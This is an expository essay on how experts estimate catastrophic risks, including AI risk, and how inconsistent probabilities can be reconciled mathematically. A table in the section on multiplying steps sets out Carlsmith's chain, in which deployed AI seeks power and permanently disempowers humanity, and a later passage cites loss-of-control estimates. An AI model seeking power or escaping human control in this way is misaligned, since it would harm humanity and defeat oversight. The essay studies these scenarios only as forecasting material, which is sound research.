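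Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record would help. They consider two forecasters who always know the true probability, one of whom never forecasts below 1%. They calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion forecasts for the Brier score to reliably favour the one without this limit. They conclude that nobody can detect a habit of overestimating rare events.

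This goes too far. The number is so large because few of the events are rare and the two forecasters never answer the same questions. Suppose the second forecaster gives a probability of 1% to each of 500 rare, independent events. If 1% is right, about five should happen, and the chance that none will is only 0.7%. If the true probabilities are nearer one in a million, almost certainly none will happen. A few hundred well-chosen questions could therefore identify a gross overestimator, which is roughly what Atanasov's experiment needs. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing when they say that skill at predicting bee stings or elections may not carry over to AI.

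Skeptics suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because of who gives them. The makeup of the tournament's participants lends this some support. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which has long worried about extinction, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually committed to the subject.

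Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would help whether the risk is high or negligible, and to reject restrictions on AI development, which they say would probably increase the risk. One reader replied under the essay that the uncertainty also applies to their claim about restrictions. If nobody can forecast extinction from AI, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident about what would make it more likely.

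Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament and was by then at the forecasting site Metaculus, defended the use of probabilities in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She argued that they can be useful for policy even when an event is unique, that they let us keep track of who predicts AI progress well, and that they work alongside scenarios and other qualitative methods. The tournament has already exposed large errors in forecasts of AI progress, but it has not yet provided evidence about the accuracy of forecasts of extinction.

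Karger's more modest defence is that a published set of numbers gives people who debate AI policy something definite to disagree with. They already assume that the risk is or isn't big enough to matter, but they seldom say how big they think it is. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, once put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at about 15% and described this as optimistic. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the remark as a sign that such numbers confuse people. It could equally be a reason to ask for the number, because a listener who heard only "I'm an optimist" would have guessed a far lower chance.

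The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor but has some sympathy for their position. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court, which excludes some good evidence because its rules have to work for people who don't trust each other. Cotra fears that if governments relaxed scientific standards of evidence, we would be more likely to get vaccine bans than careful AI regulation. But these standards also delay agreement. Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much carbon dioxide would warm the planet, and scientists took about another 80 years to reach a consensus. AI is moving too fast for that, so Cotra hopes that experiments on current systems can build agreement sooner. If that happens in time, it would meet much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, because policymakers could rely on evidence about AI systems instead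 of a survey median.

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Andrew Lohn (2026), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, proposes keeping numerical estimates but asking experts for more of them. An expert's view would be divided into three parts that add up to 1: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance. "Belief" in the catastrophe is C, and its "Plausibility" is C plus ignorance.

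Lohn's example is a die with three visible faces, one with a star and two blank, and three hidden ones. Belief in rolling a star is 1/6, because we know of one star. Plausibility is 4/6, because all three hidden faces might have stars too. Someone who had to name a single probability might say 1/3, the share of stars among the faces they can see. In general Lohn calculates it as

P = C / (C + N)

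The same probability can therefore represent very different views. An expert with strong evidence on both sides (C = 0.25, N = 0.75, no ignorance) gives a probability of 25%, and so does an expert with hardly any evidence (C = 0.001, N = 0.003, almost total ignorance). Lohn shows that the skeptical and concerned groups in the follow-up study could have the same Belief in catastrophe and differ only in how much evidence they saw against it.

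This would also change what counts as a contradiction. Belief in extinction and Belief in survival can add up to less than 1, because the remainder represents ignorance. The nesting rule still holds, since any evidence that humanity will die out is also evidence that a catastrophe will occur.

However, turning the three parts back into probabilities can create new contradictions. Suppose AI and a pandemic are the only possible causes of a catastrophe and cannot both occur. An expert assigns 0.1 to evidence for an AI catastrophe, 0.1 to evidence for a pandemic, 0.3 to evidence for one or the other, and 0.1 to evidence for neither. The remaining 0.4 is ignorance. For AI, C is 0.1 and N is 0.2 (the evidence for a pandemic plus the evidence for neither), so Lohn's formula gives 33%. It also gives 33% for a pandemic. For "AI or a pandemic", C is 0.5 and N is 0.1, so the formula gives 83%, even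 though the probabilities of the two separate causes add up to only 67%.

Lohn uses the formula for a single yes-or-no question, where it works, but it fails here because the 0.3 supports the total without supporting either cause. Superforecasters who felt a general unease about the century, not tied to any listed cause, might similarly have given a total greater than the sum of its parts.

Lohn acknowledges other difficulties. Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If the rest of each view is ignorance, the standard methods of combining them give a Belief of 32%. If the rest is certainty that no catastrophe will happen, one popular method gives 4.2% and another gives 3%. Experts have also had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, and would still have to put numbers on something nobody can measure. But asking how strong the evidence is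 on each side takes little effort, and the answers would help a policymaker tell an expert who has good grounds for 1% from one who wrote 1% because the form required a number.

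## AI risk divided into lists of harms and chains of steps

Researchers who want more than a single estimate of AI risk usually divide it into parts. They can list the harms AI might cause and ask experts for the probability of each, or break one route to disaster into steps and multiply their probabilities. The risk can look larger than the experts believe it is if the list is long, or smaller if the chain of steps is long.

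### Two surveys of AI catastrophe

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, report a Delphi study by MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read everyone's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts judged 24 kinds of AI risk, such as fraud, misalignment and concentration of power. For each kind, they spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from "negligible" to "catastrophic", according to how likely each level was within five years. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody introduced further safeguards. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI with dangerous capabilities.

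The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) seems far less worried. The Forecasting Research Institute uses it to survey several hundred experts repeatedly, along with superforecasters and members of the public. In May and June 2026 it asked how likely AI was to directly cause a global catastrophe if AI progress up to 2030 was slow or rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical work. These are the experts' medians:

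| AI progress | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even the rapid figure for 2030 is less than a twentieth of the highest figure in the Delphi study, but the two studies define a catastrophe differently. The Delphi study's definition included more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or other harms treated as comparable, such as a global collapse of democracy. LEAP's definition required the deaths of more than a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people, within five years. A LEAP catastrophe caused by AI would also count as a catastrophe in the Delphi study, so it should have a lower probability, as it does in these estimates.

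A fairer comparison uses LEAP's forecasts for a smaller AI-driven disaster, with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage. The experts' median forecasts were a 62% chance of such a disaster by 2050 and, if one happens, a 25% chance that it will come by 2031. Multiplying the two medians gives about 16%, close to the Delphi study's figures for single risks. So most of the apparent disagreement comes from comparing catastrophes of different sizes.

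Some disagreement remains, because the 16% covers AI-driven events of every kind and the threshold of 50 deaths is much easier to reach than a million. This may be partly because LEAP asked about a single event, while the Delphi study's scale doesn't specify whether one event has to cause all the damage. One of the Delphi experts wrote that even with safeguards, it would be a struggle to keep the cost of discriminatory AI under $20 billion a year. At that rate, the damage would reach $100 billion in five years without any event that most people would call a disaster.

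The Delphi study also reports means, which a few high answers can raise, while the LEAP figures are medians. The Delphi panelists were specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and they rated only risks in their own fields. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such panelists may be unusually worried. LEAP's experts include many economists and computer scientists who don't specialize in risk.

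### Votes mistaken for probabilities

To turn LEAP's scenarios into one overall probability, we would need the chance of each scenario and the risk if progress falls between slow and rapid. The Institute seems to have published the chances in November 2025, when it wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress.

But the survey question was what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. Someone who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" should answer 30%, however sure they are of that forecast. If every expert were certain that 23% would choose "rapid" and that most of the rest would choose "moderate", the average answer for "rapid" would be 23%, even though every expert gave it no chance of being the most common choice.

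A forecast of the vote can equal a probability if an expert expects the whole panel to agree. If that expert thinks there is a 23% chance that the panel will agree on "rapid", the expected vote share for "rapid" is also 23%. The question did not include an instruction to assume that the panel would agree.

The first description also wrongly implied that the events in the rapid scenario would happen, when panelists only had to find it the closest of three scenarios. Readers pointed out both problems, and the Institute corrected its wording. The report now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The answers didn't change, but they aren't suitable as weights in the law of total probability.

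A later LEAP question, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, avoids the problem. Respondents estimate the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. The outcome still depends on a vote, but the answer is the probability of a definite event.

### At least one of many

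If 18 risks each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so depends on how much they overlap. For any list of risks with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

largest *p* ≤ P(at least one) ≤ *p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ

with 100% as the upper limit if the sum is higher. For independent risks, we multiply the chances of escape, as with yearly pandemic risks.

| How the 18 risks are related | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
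|---|---|
| They always happen together | 10% |
| They share a cause that has a 20% chance, and each has a 50% chance if it occurs | 20% |
| They are independent | 85% |
| They overlap as little as possible | 100% |

The 18 risks can't all be mutually exclusive, because at 10% each their probabilities add up to 180%. At most ten risks of 10% each can be mutually exclusive.

In the Delphi study, the lower limit for the chance of at least one listed harm is 21.5%, the figure for the largest single risk. The true figure is probably much closer to that than to 85%, because the categories overlap heavily. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" (21.5%) and "weapons and cyberattacks" (21.0%). "Competitive dynamics" covers races that lead developers to release unsafe AI, and much of the resulting harm would also fall under another category.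 The study's supplement says the categories were designed to be mutually exclusive, but the main text correctly says they aren't. LEAP's 16% for any AI-driven event also suggests a large overlap, although it comes from a different panel and covers fewer kinds of harm.

Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and that catastrophes are likely to be correlated. The University of Queensland (2026) heeded this warning when it announced "at least a 10 per cent chance" of a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) gave a one-in-five chance that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do enough harm to kill millions of people. This leaves out the financial and political harms that also counted. The chance of a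 million deaths can't be higher than the chance of a million deaths or any of the other harms, and could be far lower.

The length of the list may also have affected the answers. Small overestimates on each of 24 questions add up, as they did when experts on the Cuban missile crisis judged six violent endings separately. The five levels of harm may have had an effect too, because partition dependence would pull the answer for "catastrophic" towards an equal share of 20%. If the equal share made up a quarter of the weight in each answer, an expert who considered a catastrophe impossible would still give it 5%. Even with cost-effective safeguards, the estimate for catastrophic harm was at least 5% for all 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content and AI that works less well for some groups of people. These estimates may reflect what the experts believed, but a pull towards equal shares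 would also produce them.

An experiment could separate the two explanations. The 24 risks already belong to seven broader domains, so researchers could randomly assign some experts to judge all 24 risks, others to judge the seven domains, and others to judge AI as a whole. Everyone would also estimate the probability of at least one catastrophe. If the list has no effect, these estimates should agree across the groups, apart from random variation. To test the effect of the levels, researchers could merge the lowest three into one for half the experts. An even split across the levels would then give "catastrophic" 33% instead of 20%, but an expert with a firm opinion would have no reason to change their answer.

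### The unexpected

A list of hazards also needs a category for hazards it doesn't name. In 2024 the forecasting group Samotsvety published a list of disasters that might directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years. Seven forecasters contributed, though not all answered every question.

| Calamity | Probability |
|---|---|
| War | 23% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% |
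| The unexpected | 21% |
| A third world war | 12% |
| AI | 10% |
| Climate change | 2.5% |
| Accident with biological or chemical agents | 2.4% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% |

Every other entry, from volcanoes to an alien invasion, had a probability of 1% or less. The entries overlap on purpose. For example, a biological weapon invented by AI and used in a third world war would count under AI, biological weapons and both kinds of war.

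"The unexpected" ranked third, but only four forecasters judged this category, and their answers ranged from 15% to 30%. The ranking amused one forecaster because the group had tried so hard to list everything. By contrast, the students and mechanics who judged fault trees gave too little probability to "all other problems".

One of them noticed that the other probabilities added up to about 1 and reasoned that the chance of a surprise should be somewhat lower than that. The sum is a poor guide to that chance because it is the expected number of entries that come true, and it doesn't account for events that aren't on the list. It also counts a third world war twice, since that is also a war.

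The same forecaster had the better idea of counting how many past catastrophes would have been surprises. A 21% chance over ten years is about 2.3% a year, or roughly one event every 43 years. Famines in the Soviet Union in the early 1930s and in China around 1960 each killed more than a million people in a year, and the table has no entry for famine. So 21% is not absurd, although a famine would hardly be unexpected in the ordinary sense. The category mixes hazards nobody has thought of with familiar ones that the table doesn't list.

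Removing an entry from the list would test whether forecasters use "the unexpected" consistently. If natural pandemics had no entry, they would count as unexpected. The probability of "the unexpected" should then rise from 21% to somewhere between 22% and 43%, or to about 38% if the two are independent. If it stayed near 21%, the forecasters would be giving a standard figure for surprises without checking which risks it had to include.

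Two comments on the AI entry show how forecasters arrived at their numbers. In one, a forecaster gave superintelligence a 40% chance of arriving within ten years, with a 70% chance of a million deaths if it came and 20% if it didn't. By the law of total probability, the overall chance of a million deaths is then 40%, which matches the highest of the six answers. In the other, a forecaster described wavering between 0.2% and 20% and suggested taking the geometric mean, which is 2%. But a forecaster who finds 0.2% and 20% equally credible should answer with their ordinary average, 10.1%, which is about five times higher.

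### Multiplying the steps

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written for the foundation Open Philanthropy, contains the best-known chain of steps for AI. It divides one kind of catastrophe into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gives each a probability, given that the earlier ones are true.

| Claim | Probability, given the earlier claims | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
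| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that is highly capable, makes plans and understands power | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 80% | 52% |
| Versions that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than attractive versions that do | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do, say, over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
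| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith called his result of about 5% "highly-unstable", and by May 2022 he had raised it to more than 10%. Modest changes to the individual probabilities can cause a shift that large. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points increases the product to 12%, and lowering each by ten points reduces it to 1.8%. Reviewers who assigned their own probabilities to the claims reached overall estimates from far below 1% to well over 50%.

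Critics of such chains say that multiplying the probabilities of many steps tends to give too low a result. In 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican presidential nomination into six stages. He gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which made the overall chance about 2%. Trump won the nomination. His win doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but Yudkowsky uses the case to illustrate what he calls the multiple-stage fallacy.

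People can misjudge the later steps in a chain by failing to imagine that the earlier ones have really happened. A candidate who has passed five stages is probably stronger than anyone thought at the start, so the chance of passing the sixth should be higher. Similarly, if AI systems have already done a trillion dollars of damage while seeking power, earlier safeguards have failed, so the next step should also be more likely. Carlsmith's probabilities are conditional, so the method allows for this, but a person filling in the numbers may not adjust them enough.

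Another suspected cause is reluctance to give any step a probability close to 100%. If someone's answers are pulled towards 50%, the probability of the whole chain comes out too low when they believe each step is likely, and too high when they believe each step is unlikely. Suppose there are six steps and the answers give a weight of 30% to the equal split, as in the earlier examples. A person who believes each step has a 90% chance will state 78% for each, which gives a product of 23% instead of 53%. A person who believes each step has a 10% chance will state 22% for each, which gives about one in 9,000 instead of one in a million.

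The multiplication itself is correct, and it prevents conjunction errors like those in Istanbul, because each new step can only lower the product or leave it unchanged.

A chain also covers only one route to catastrophe. If one of Carlsmith's claims is false, that catastrophe doesn't happen, but another might, and Carlsmith says there are other ways to worry about AI. If we accept these probabilities, the 5% is therefore a minimum for existential catastrophe from AI as a whole. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* estimates a probability of about 6% for existential catastrophe through loss of control, assuming that artificial general intelligence arrives by 2070. Adding other AI-related routes doubles the total to about 12%.

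An expert can coherently give 5% to Carlsmith's chain and 15% to existential catastrophe from AI. But if the expert also judges the chain's final outcome directly, using the same definition, and answers 15%, that conflicts with the 5% from multiplying the steps. The multiplication doesn't show which answer is wrong, so the expert has to go back through the steps and see whether any conditional probability now looks too low.

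### Averaging by mistake

Lists can also mislead their readers. Uma Karmarkar and Daniella Kupor reported in 2023 that people judged an outcome less likely after seeing the probability of each way it could happen. They called this the Unlikelihood Effect and found it in 13 experiments. It seems to contradict support theory, which predicts that unpacking an event makes it seem more likely. The difference is that participants in these experiments saw a small probability for every part.

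In one experiment, all participants read that a person had a 58% chance of a flea bite that causes an infection. Some read that a single species of flea was responsible, while others saw seven species with chances of around 8% each. The total chance was the same for both groups, but people who saw seven species rated the infection as less likely.

Ingendahl, Woitzel and Alves (2024) reanalysed the original data in *Who shows the Unlikelihood Effect* and found that much of the effect came from a small minority of participants, who gave very low answers when they saw several small probabilities. Most participants who saw them gave answers near the correct total. In five of the experiments, the version with several probabilities didn't state the total, so participants had to add up the parts themselves.

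Ingendahl and colleagues repeated the flea experiment with 200 people and asked them to explain their answers. Of those who saw one species, 84% mentioned the 58% total, compared with 61% of those who saw seven. Among people who mentioned it, the effect disappeared. Some of the others had averaged the seven probabilities instead of adding them, which gives about 8%. People who mention the total may be more careful, so this comparison alone can't establish the cause. But in further experiments, checking that people remembered the total, showing them a diagram or giving them a practice calculation reduced the effect and sometimes removed it.

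This makes the Unlikelihood Effect look more like an arithmetic mistake than a general tendency to find divided risks less threatening. Either way, it could matter for a published list of AI risks. A reader who averages 18 risks of 10% will conclude that the overall danger is 10%, the lowest value those probabilities allow. For a chain of steps, averaging makes the estimate too high. Carlsmith's six probabilities average 64%, more than twelve times their product.

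People also have trouble making decisions that involve several risks. In *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025) asked participants to divide $100 million among projects against three independent disasters. The aim was to maximize the chance of surviving all three. This is the product of the separate chances, so a percentage point gained is worth most where survival is least likely. If there are two disasters, with survival chances of 4% and 40%, raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because the overall chance becomes 3.6% instead of 3.2%.

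The 783 people in the first experiment spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the disasters they were least likely to survive. This mistake would matter less for risks like those in the Delphi study. Raising the chance of escape by one percentage point is only about 15% more valuable when that chance is 78.5% than when it is 90%. For such risks, a government should care more about which one it can reduce most cheaply.

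### Conditional trees

A conditional tree includes the steps of a chain but also covers what happens if a step fails. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues developed the method at the Forecasting Research Institute by interviewing 21 experts and three superforecasters (*Conditional Trees*, 2024). Each interviewee first estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change this estimate considerably and had at least a 10% chance of happening, sometimes on the assumption that a previous event in the tree had happened.

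The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions. One was whether, by 2030, AI systems in some country would exclude large numbers of people from ordinary life, for example by preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election. Eight superforecasters estimated the probability of each event and the risk of extinction both if it happened and if it didn't.

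These answers can be checked for coherence against the overall risk, as in the nuclear survey. In Carlsmith's chain, if any step fails, that kind of catastrophe does not happen, whereas a tree allows for other routes to catastrophe.

The researchers ranked the questions by how much the answer could be expected to change a forecaster's estimate. A question about an event that would change the estimate enormously but almost certainly won't happen gets a low score. Among questions due to be answered by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting websites. This result is promising, but it is based on difficult conditional forecasts that eight people made very quickly.

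Combining several people's trees can bring back the contradictions. The experts had answered different sets of questions, so McCaslin and colleagues drew a group tree by multiplying the experts' average extinction risk of 17% by the average factor by which each event would raise or lower it. Here are two coherent experts for whom this method fails:

| | Chance of the event | Risk multiplied by, if it happens | Risk multiplied by, if it doesn't |
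|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 5 | 0.56 |
| Expert 2 | 90% | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Average | 50% | 3.05 | 0.33 |

The weighted average of the two factors must be 1, as it is for each expert. The group's average is about 1.7, so a tree that starts with a risk of 17% implies a risk of about 29%. Checking each expert's tree before combining the trees would not catch this inconsistency, because neither expert has made a mistake.

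## Turning inconsistent probabilities into consistent ones

An analyst who finds contradictory answers in a completed survey can delete them, as Williams and colleagues did in their nuclear survey, or change them until they obey the rules of probability. The second option, called coherentizing, replaces an incoherent set of probabilities with the nearest coherent set. Lindley, Tversky and Brown (1978), in *On the Reconciliation of Probability Assessments*, compare it to land surveying. Measured angles and distances rarely fit the laws of geometry exactly, but a surveyor can use those laws to combine the measurements into a more precise map.

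In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues tested a method for making probabilities coherent on college students' estimates of the chances of various kinds of weather. No student's estimates were coherent, but the method produced coherent probabilities close to their answers.

### A worked repair

Suppose an expert sorts global catastrophes by main cause into four categories that don't overlap and together cover every case. The expert assigns the categories probabilities of 6%, 5%, 4% and 3%, which add up to 18%, but assigns a probability of only 12% to a catastrophe from any cause.

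The analyst first lists the five events and writes down the rules that connect them. Here the total must equal the sum of the causes, and every probability must lie between 0% and 100%. The analyst then chooses a way to measure how far a new set of answers is from the old one. The most common choice is to square each change and add up the squares. If p₁ to p₄ are the new causes and T is the new total, the task is to minimize

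(p₁ − 6)² + (p₂ − 5)² + (p₃ − 4)² + (p₄ − 3)² + (T − 12)²

while keeping T = p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄.

Squaring penalizes one large change more than several small ones. Raising only the total, by six points, gives a sum of squared changes of 36. Moving all five answers by 1.2 points closes the same gap with a sum of 5 × 1.2², or 7.2, the smallest possible. This method, least squares, therefore lowers the causes to 4.8%, 3.8%, 2.8% and 1.8% and raises the total to 13.2%.

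Applying a wrong consistency rule can do more harm than leaving a contradiction in place. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the superforecasters' medians for extinction from five named causes added up to 0.47%, and their median for extinction from any cause was 1%. The list left room for other causes, so the difference needed no correction. If an analyst treated the medians as one person's answers and assumed that the five causes covered everything, least squares would raise each cause by about 0.09 percentage points, which would multiply the estimated risk from natural pathogens by 50.

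Even with the right rules, the nearest coherent answers may be ones that nobody would believe. One expert gives 5% to "AI escapes human control" and 7% to "AI escapes human control and humanity dies out as a result". Least squares makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule, so it moves both answers to 6%. This implies that humanity is certain to die out if AI escapes.

### Small probabilities and the choice of distance

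If the fourth cause in the worked example were 0.5% instead of 3%, the causes would add up to 15.5%, which is 3.5 points above the stated total, and each of the five answers should move by 0.7 points. But this would put the fourth cause at −0.2%, which is impossible, so the analyst has to stop it at zero and divide the remaining three-point gap equally among the other four answers. The causes become 5.25%, 4.25%, 3.25% and 0%, and the total becomes 12.75%.

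The expert thought the fourth cause was unlikely, but the repair gives it a probability of zero. Least squares penalizes a half-point change equally whether it takes 6% to 5.5% or 0.5% to zero. This suits catastrophic risks poorly, because the difference between a small probability and zero can matter a great deal.

Relative entropy is a measure of distance that pays more attention to proportions. For a stated probability *q* and a new one *p*, it adds up

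p × ln(p/q) − p + q

over all the answers, where ln is the natural logarithm. Pettigrew (2017), in *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree*, compares the two methods for answers that should add up to 100%. Least squares adds the same amount to each answer, if no answer hits a limit, while relative entropy multiplies each by the same factor. In our example, relative entropy multiplies the causes by about 0.88 and divides the total by the same factor. The new total, 13.6%, is the geometric mean of 12% and 15.5%. (Swapping *p* and *q* in the formula gives their ordinary mean, 13.75%.)

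Two other methods use log-odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Hess and Levine discuss binary relative entropy, which also counts the change in the probability that each event does *not* happen:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In our example, it lowers the log-odds of every cause by the same amount and raises the log-odds of the total by that amount. Lindley and colleagues instead consider applying least squares to the log-odds, and suggest this may suit small probabilities better than ordinary least squares.

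| | Stated | Least squares | Relative entropy | Binary relative entropy | Least squares on log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause 1 | 6% | 5.25% | 5.28% | 5.26% | 5.51% |
| Cause 2 | 5% | 4.25% | 4.40% | 4.37% | 4.65% |
| Cause 3 | 4% | 3.25% | 3.52% | 3.50% | 3.77% |
| Cause 4 | 0.5% | 0% | 0.44% | 0.43% | 0.50% |
| Total | 12% | 12.75% | 13.64% | 13.56% | 14.43% |

All three alternatives keep the fourth cause's probability above zero. Least squares on log-odds hardly changes that probability but raises the total more than any other method, because a one-percentage-point change is smaller on the log-odds scale for a large probability than for a small one.

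The result of least squares also depends on how finely the expert divided the causes. If the expert in the first example had split the 3% cause into two causes of 1.5%, six answers would share the six-point gap, so each would move by one point. The two halves would end up at 0.5% each, or 1% together, whereas the undivided cause ended up at 1.8%. Relative entropy gives the same result either way, because its factor depends only on the stated total and the sum of the causes. With least squares, the partition can therefore distort an expert's numbers both when the expert fills in the form and when the analyst repairs the answers.

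When a contradiction is large, the choice of distance can change the conclusion. Hess and Levine consider three events, exactly one of which must happen, with stated probabilities of 10%, 60% and 99%. Binary relative entropy reduces the 60% to 11%, but the same measure with *p* and *q* swapped reduces it only to 30%. They recommend the first version to a forecaster correcting their own answers who expects a logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. The swapped version is better for combining independent sources that each cover one event. If each source reports how often an event occurred in its own trials, and the analyst weights each report by the number of trials, the swapped version finds the probabilities that make those reports most likely.

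### A better score whatever happens

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the main argument for choosing the nearest coherent set. He proved that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total Brier penalty however events turn out. No other set has a lower penalty than a coherent set in every outcome. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that a set of probabilities fails this test exactly when it fails the Dutch book test.

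Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007; journal version 2009) proved the same result for every continuous proper scoring rule in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score only by stating what they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 60% chance expects a squared penalty of 0.24 if they say 60%, and 0.2425 if they say 65%. If the penalty were the unsquared distance from the outcome, they would expect 0.48 for saying 60% and 0.47 for saying 65%, so they would do better by exaggerating.

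To picture the theorem, we can plot the answers of the expert who gave 6% to extinction and 96% to survival as a point on a square, with extinction along one side and survival along the other. The only possible outcomes are the corners (1, 0), for extinction, and (0, 1), for survival. Coherent answers lie on the straight line between these corners. The expert's point is slightly off the line, and the nearest point on it is 5% and 95%. The shortest path to the line meets it at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the new point is closer to both corners than the old one. The total Brier penalty is the squared distance to the corner for the actual outcome, so the new answers score better whichever outcome occurs.

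Each additional question adds a dimension to the picture. Each possible outcome is still a corner, and the coherent sets fill the solid shape between the corners. For two events and their conjunction, the shape is a tetrahedron. An incoherent set lies outside the shape, and the nearest point of the shape is closer to every corner than the incoherent set is. The argument works for other proper scoring rules if the analyst uses the matching distance. Squared distance matches the Brier score, and binary relative entropy matches the logarithmic score.

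Least squares reduces the total squared error by at least the squared distance between the original and repaired answers. In the first worked example, this distance is 5 × 0.012², or 0.00072. The table compares the total squared error over the five answers for least squares and two simpler repairs.

| Answers | Total | Penalty if no catastrophe happens | Penalty if cause 1 happens |
|---|---|---|---|
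| Expert's original answers | 12% | 0.02300 | 1.66300 |
| Least squares | 13.2% | 0.02228 | 1.66228 |
| Keep the total, shrink the causes in proportion | 12% | 0.01822 | 1.69822 |
| Keep the causes, raise the total | 18% | 0.04100 | 1.56100 |

Least squares improves the score in both cases, but only by 3% if no catastrophe happens and by 0.04% if cause 1 happens. The other two repairs are also coherent, yet each scores worse than the original answers in one of the two cases. The theorem therefore doesn't mean that every coherent set scores better than every incoherent one.

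The guarantee also applies only to the sum over all the answers. If cause 1 happens, lowering its probability from 6% to 4.8% makes that answer less accurate, and the total improves only because the other four answers improve.

A repair that improves one score can make another much worse. When the fourth cause had a probability of 0.5%, least squares cut it to zero. This repair improves the Brier score even if the fourth cause happens, because the changes to the other answers more than make up for the error. But the logarithmic penalty would then be infinite, because the repaired answers gave the fourth cause zero probability.

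Least squares on log-odds handles small probabilities gently, but it has no such guarantee for either score. In the example above, it raises the total so much that the repaired answers score worse than the originals under both rules if no catastrophe happens, which is by far the most likely outcome.

### Combining thousands of answers

With several experts, an analyst can repair each person's answers and then average them, or average first and repair the result. Pettigrew shows that the order makes no difference with ordinary averaging and least squares, at least when no probability hits the limits of 0% or 100%, but it can matter with other combinations. In his example, two epidemiologists judge whether the next flu pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 50% to yes and 10% to no, and Benito gives 20% and 60%. Their answers average 35% for yes and 35% for no, which either least squares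 or relative entropy repairs to 50% each. But if the analyst first uses relative entropy to repair each person's answers, Amira's "yes" becomes 83% and Benito's becomes 25%, for an average of 54%.

Experts on a panel often answer different questions, which rules out simple averaging. Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed putting everyone's answers into one list and finding the coherent set of probabilities nearest to that list. If the experts are all coherent and answer the same questions, this gives their ordinary average. *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* also deals with experts who contradict themselves or skip questions.

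The calculation grows quickly with the number of events. A direct method needs a probability for every combination of outcomes, and thirty yes-or-no events have over a billion combinations. The general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

*Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* describes a faster algorithm that repairs one small group of related events at a time, such as two events and their conjunction. It replaces the group's probabilities with the nearest coherent ones, then moves to the next group. Repairing one group can make an earlier one incoherent again, so the algorithm cycles through the groups until the probabilities settle. In tests on five sets of forecasts, this happened within ten rounds. The largest set, with 1,598 forecasts, took about ten seconds, compared with several hours for Osherson and Vardi's method.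 Each round lowers the total Brier penalty or leaves it unchanged, whichever events occur, and the repaired forecasts in these tests were more accurate than the originals.

The shortcut can miss contradictions that involve several groups. Suppose an expert gives three events a 50% chance each, and a 0% chance that any two of them happen together. The judgments about any two events are consistent, because their probabilities add up to 100%. But the probabilities of all three add up to 150%, which is impossible for events that can't happen together.

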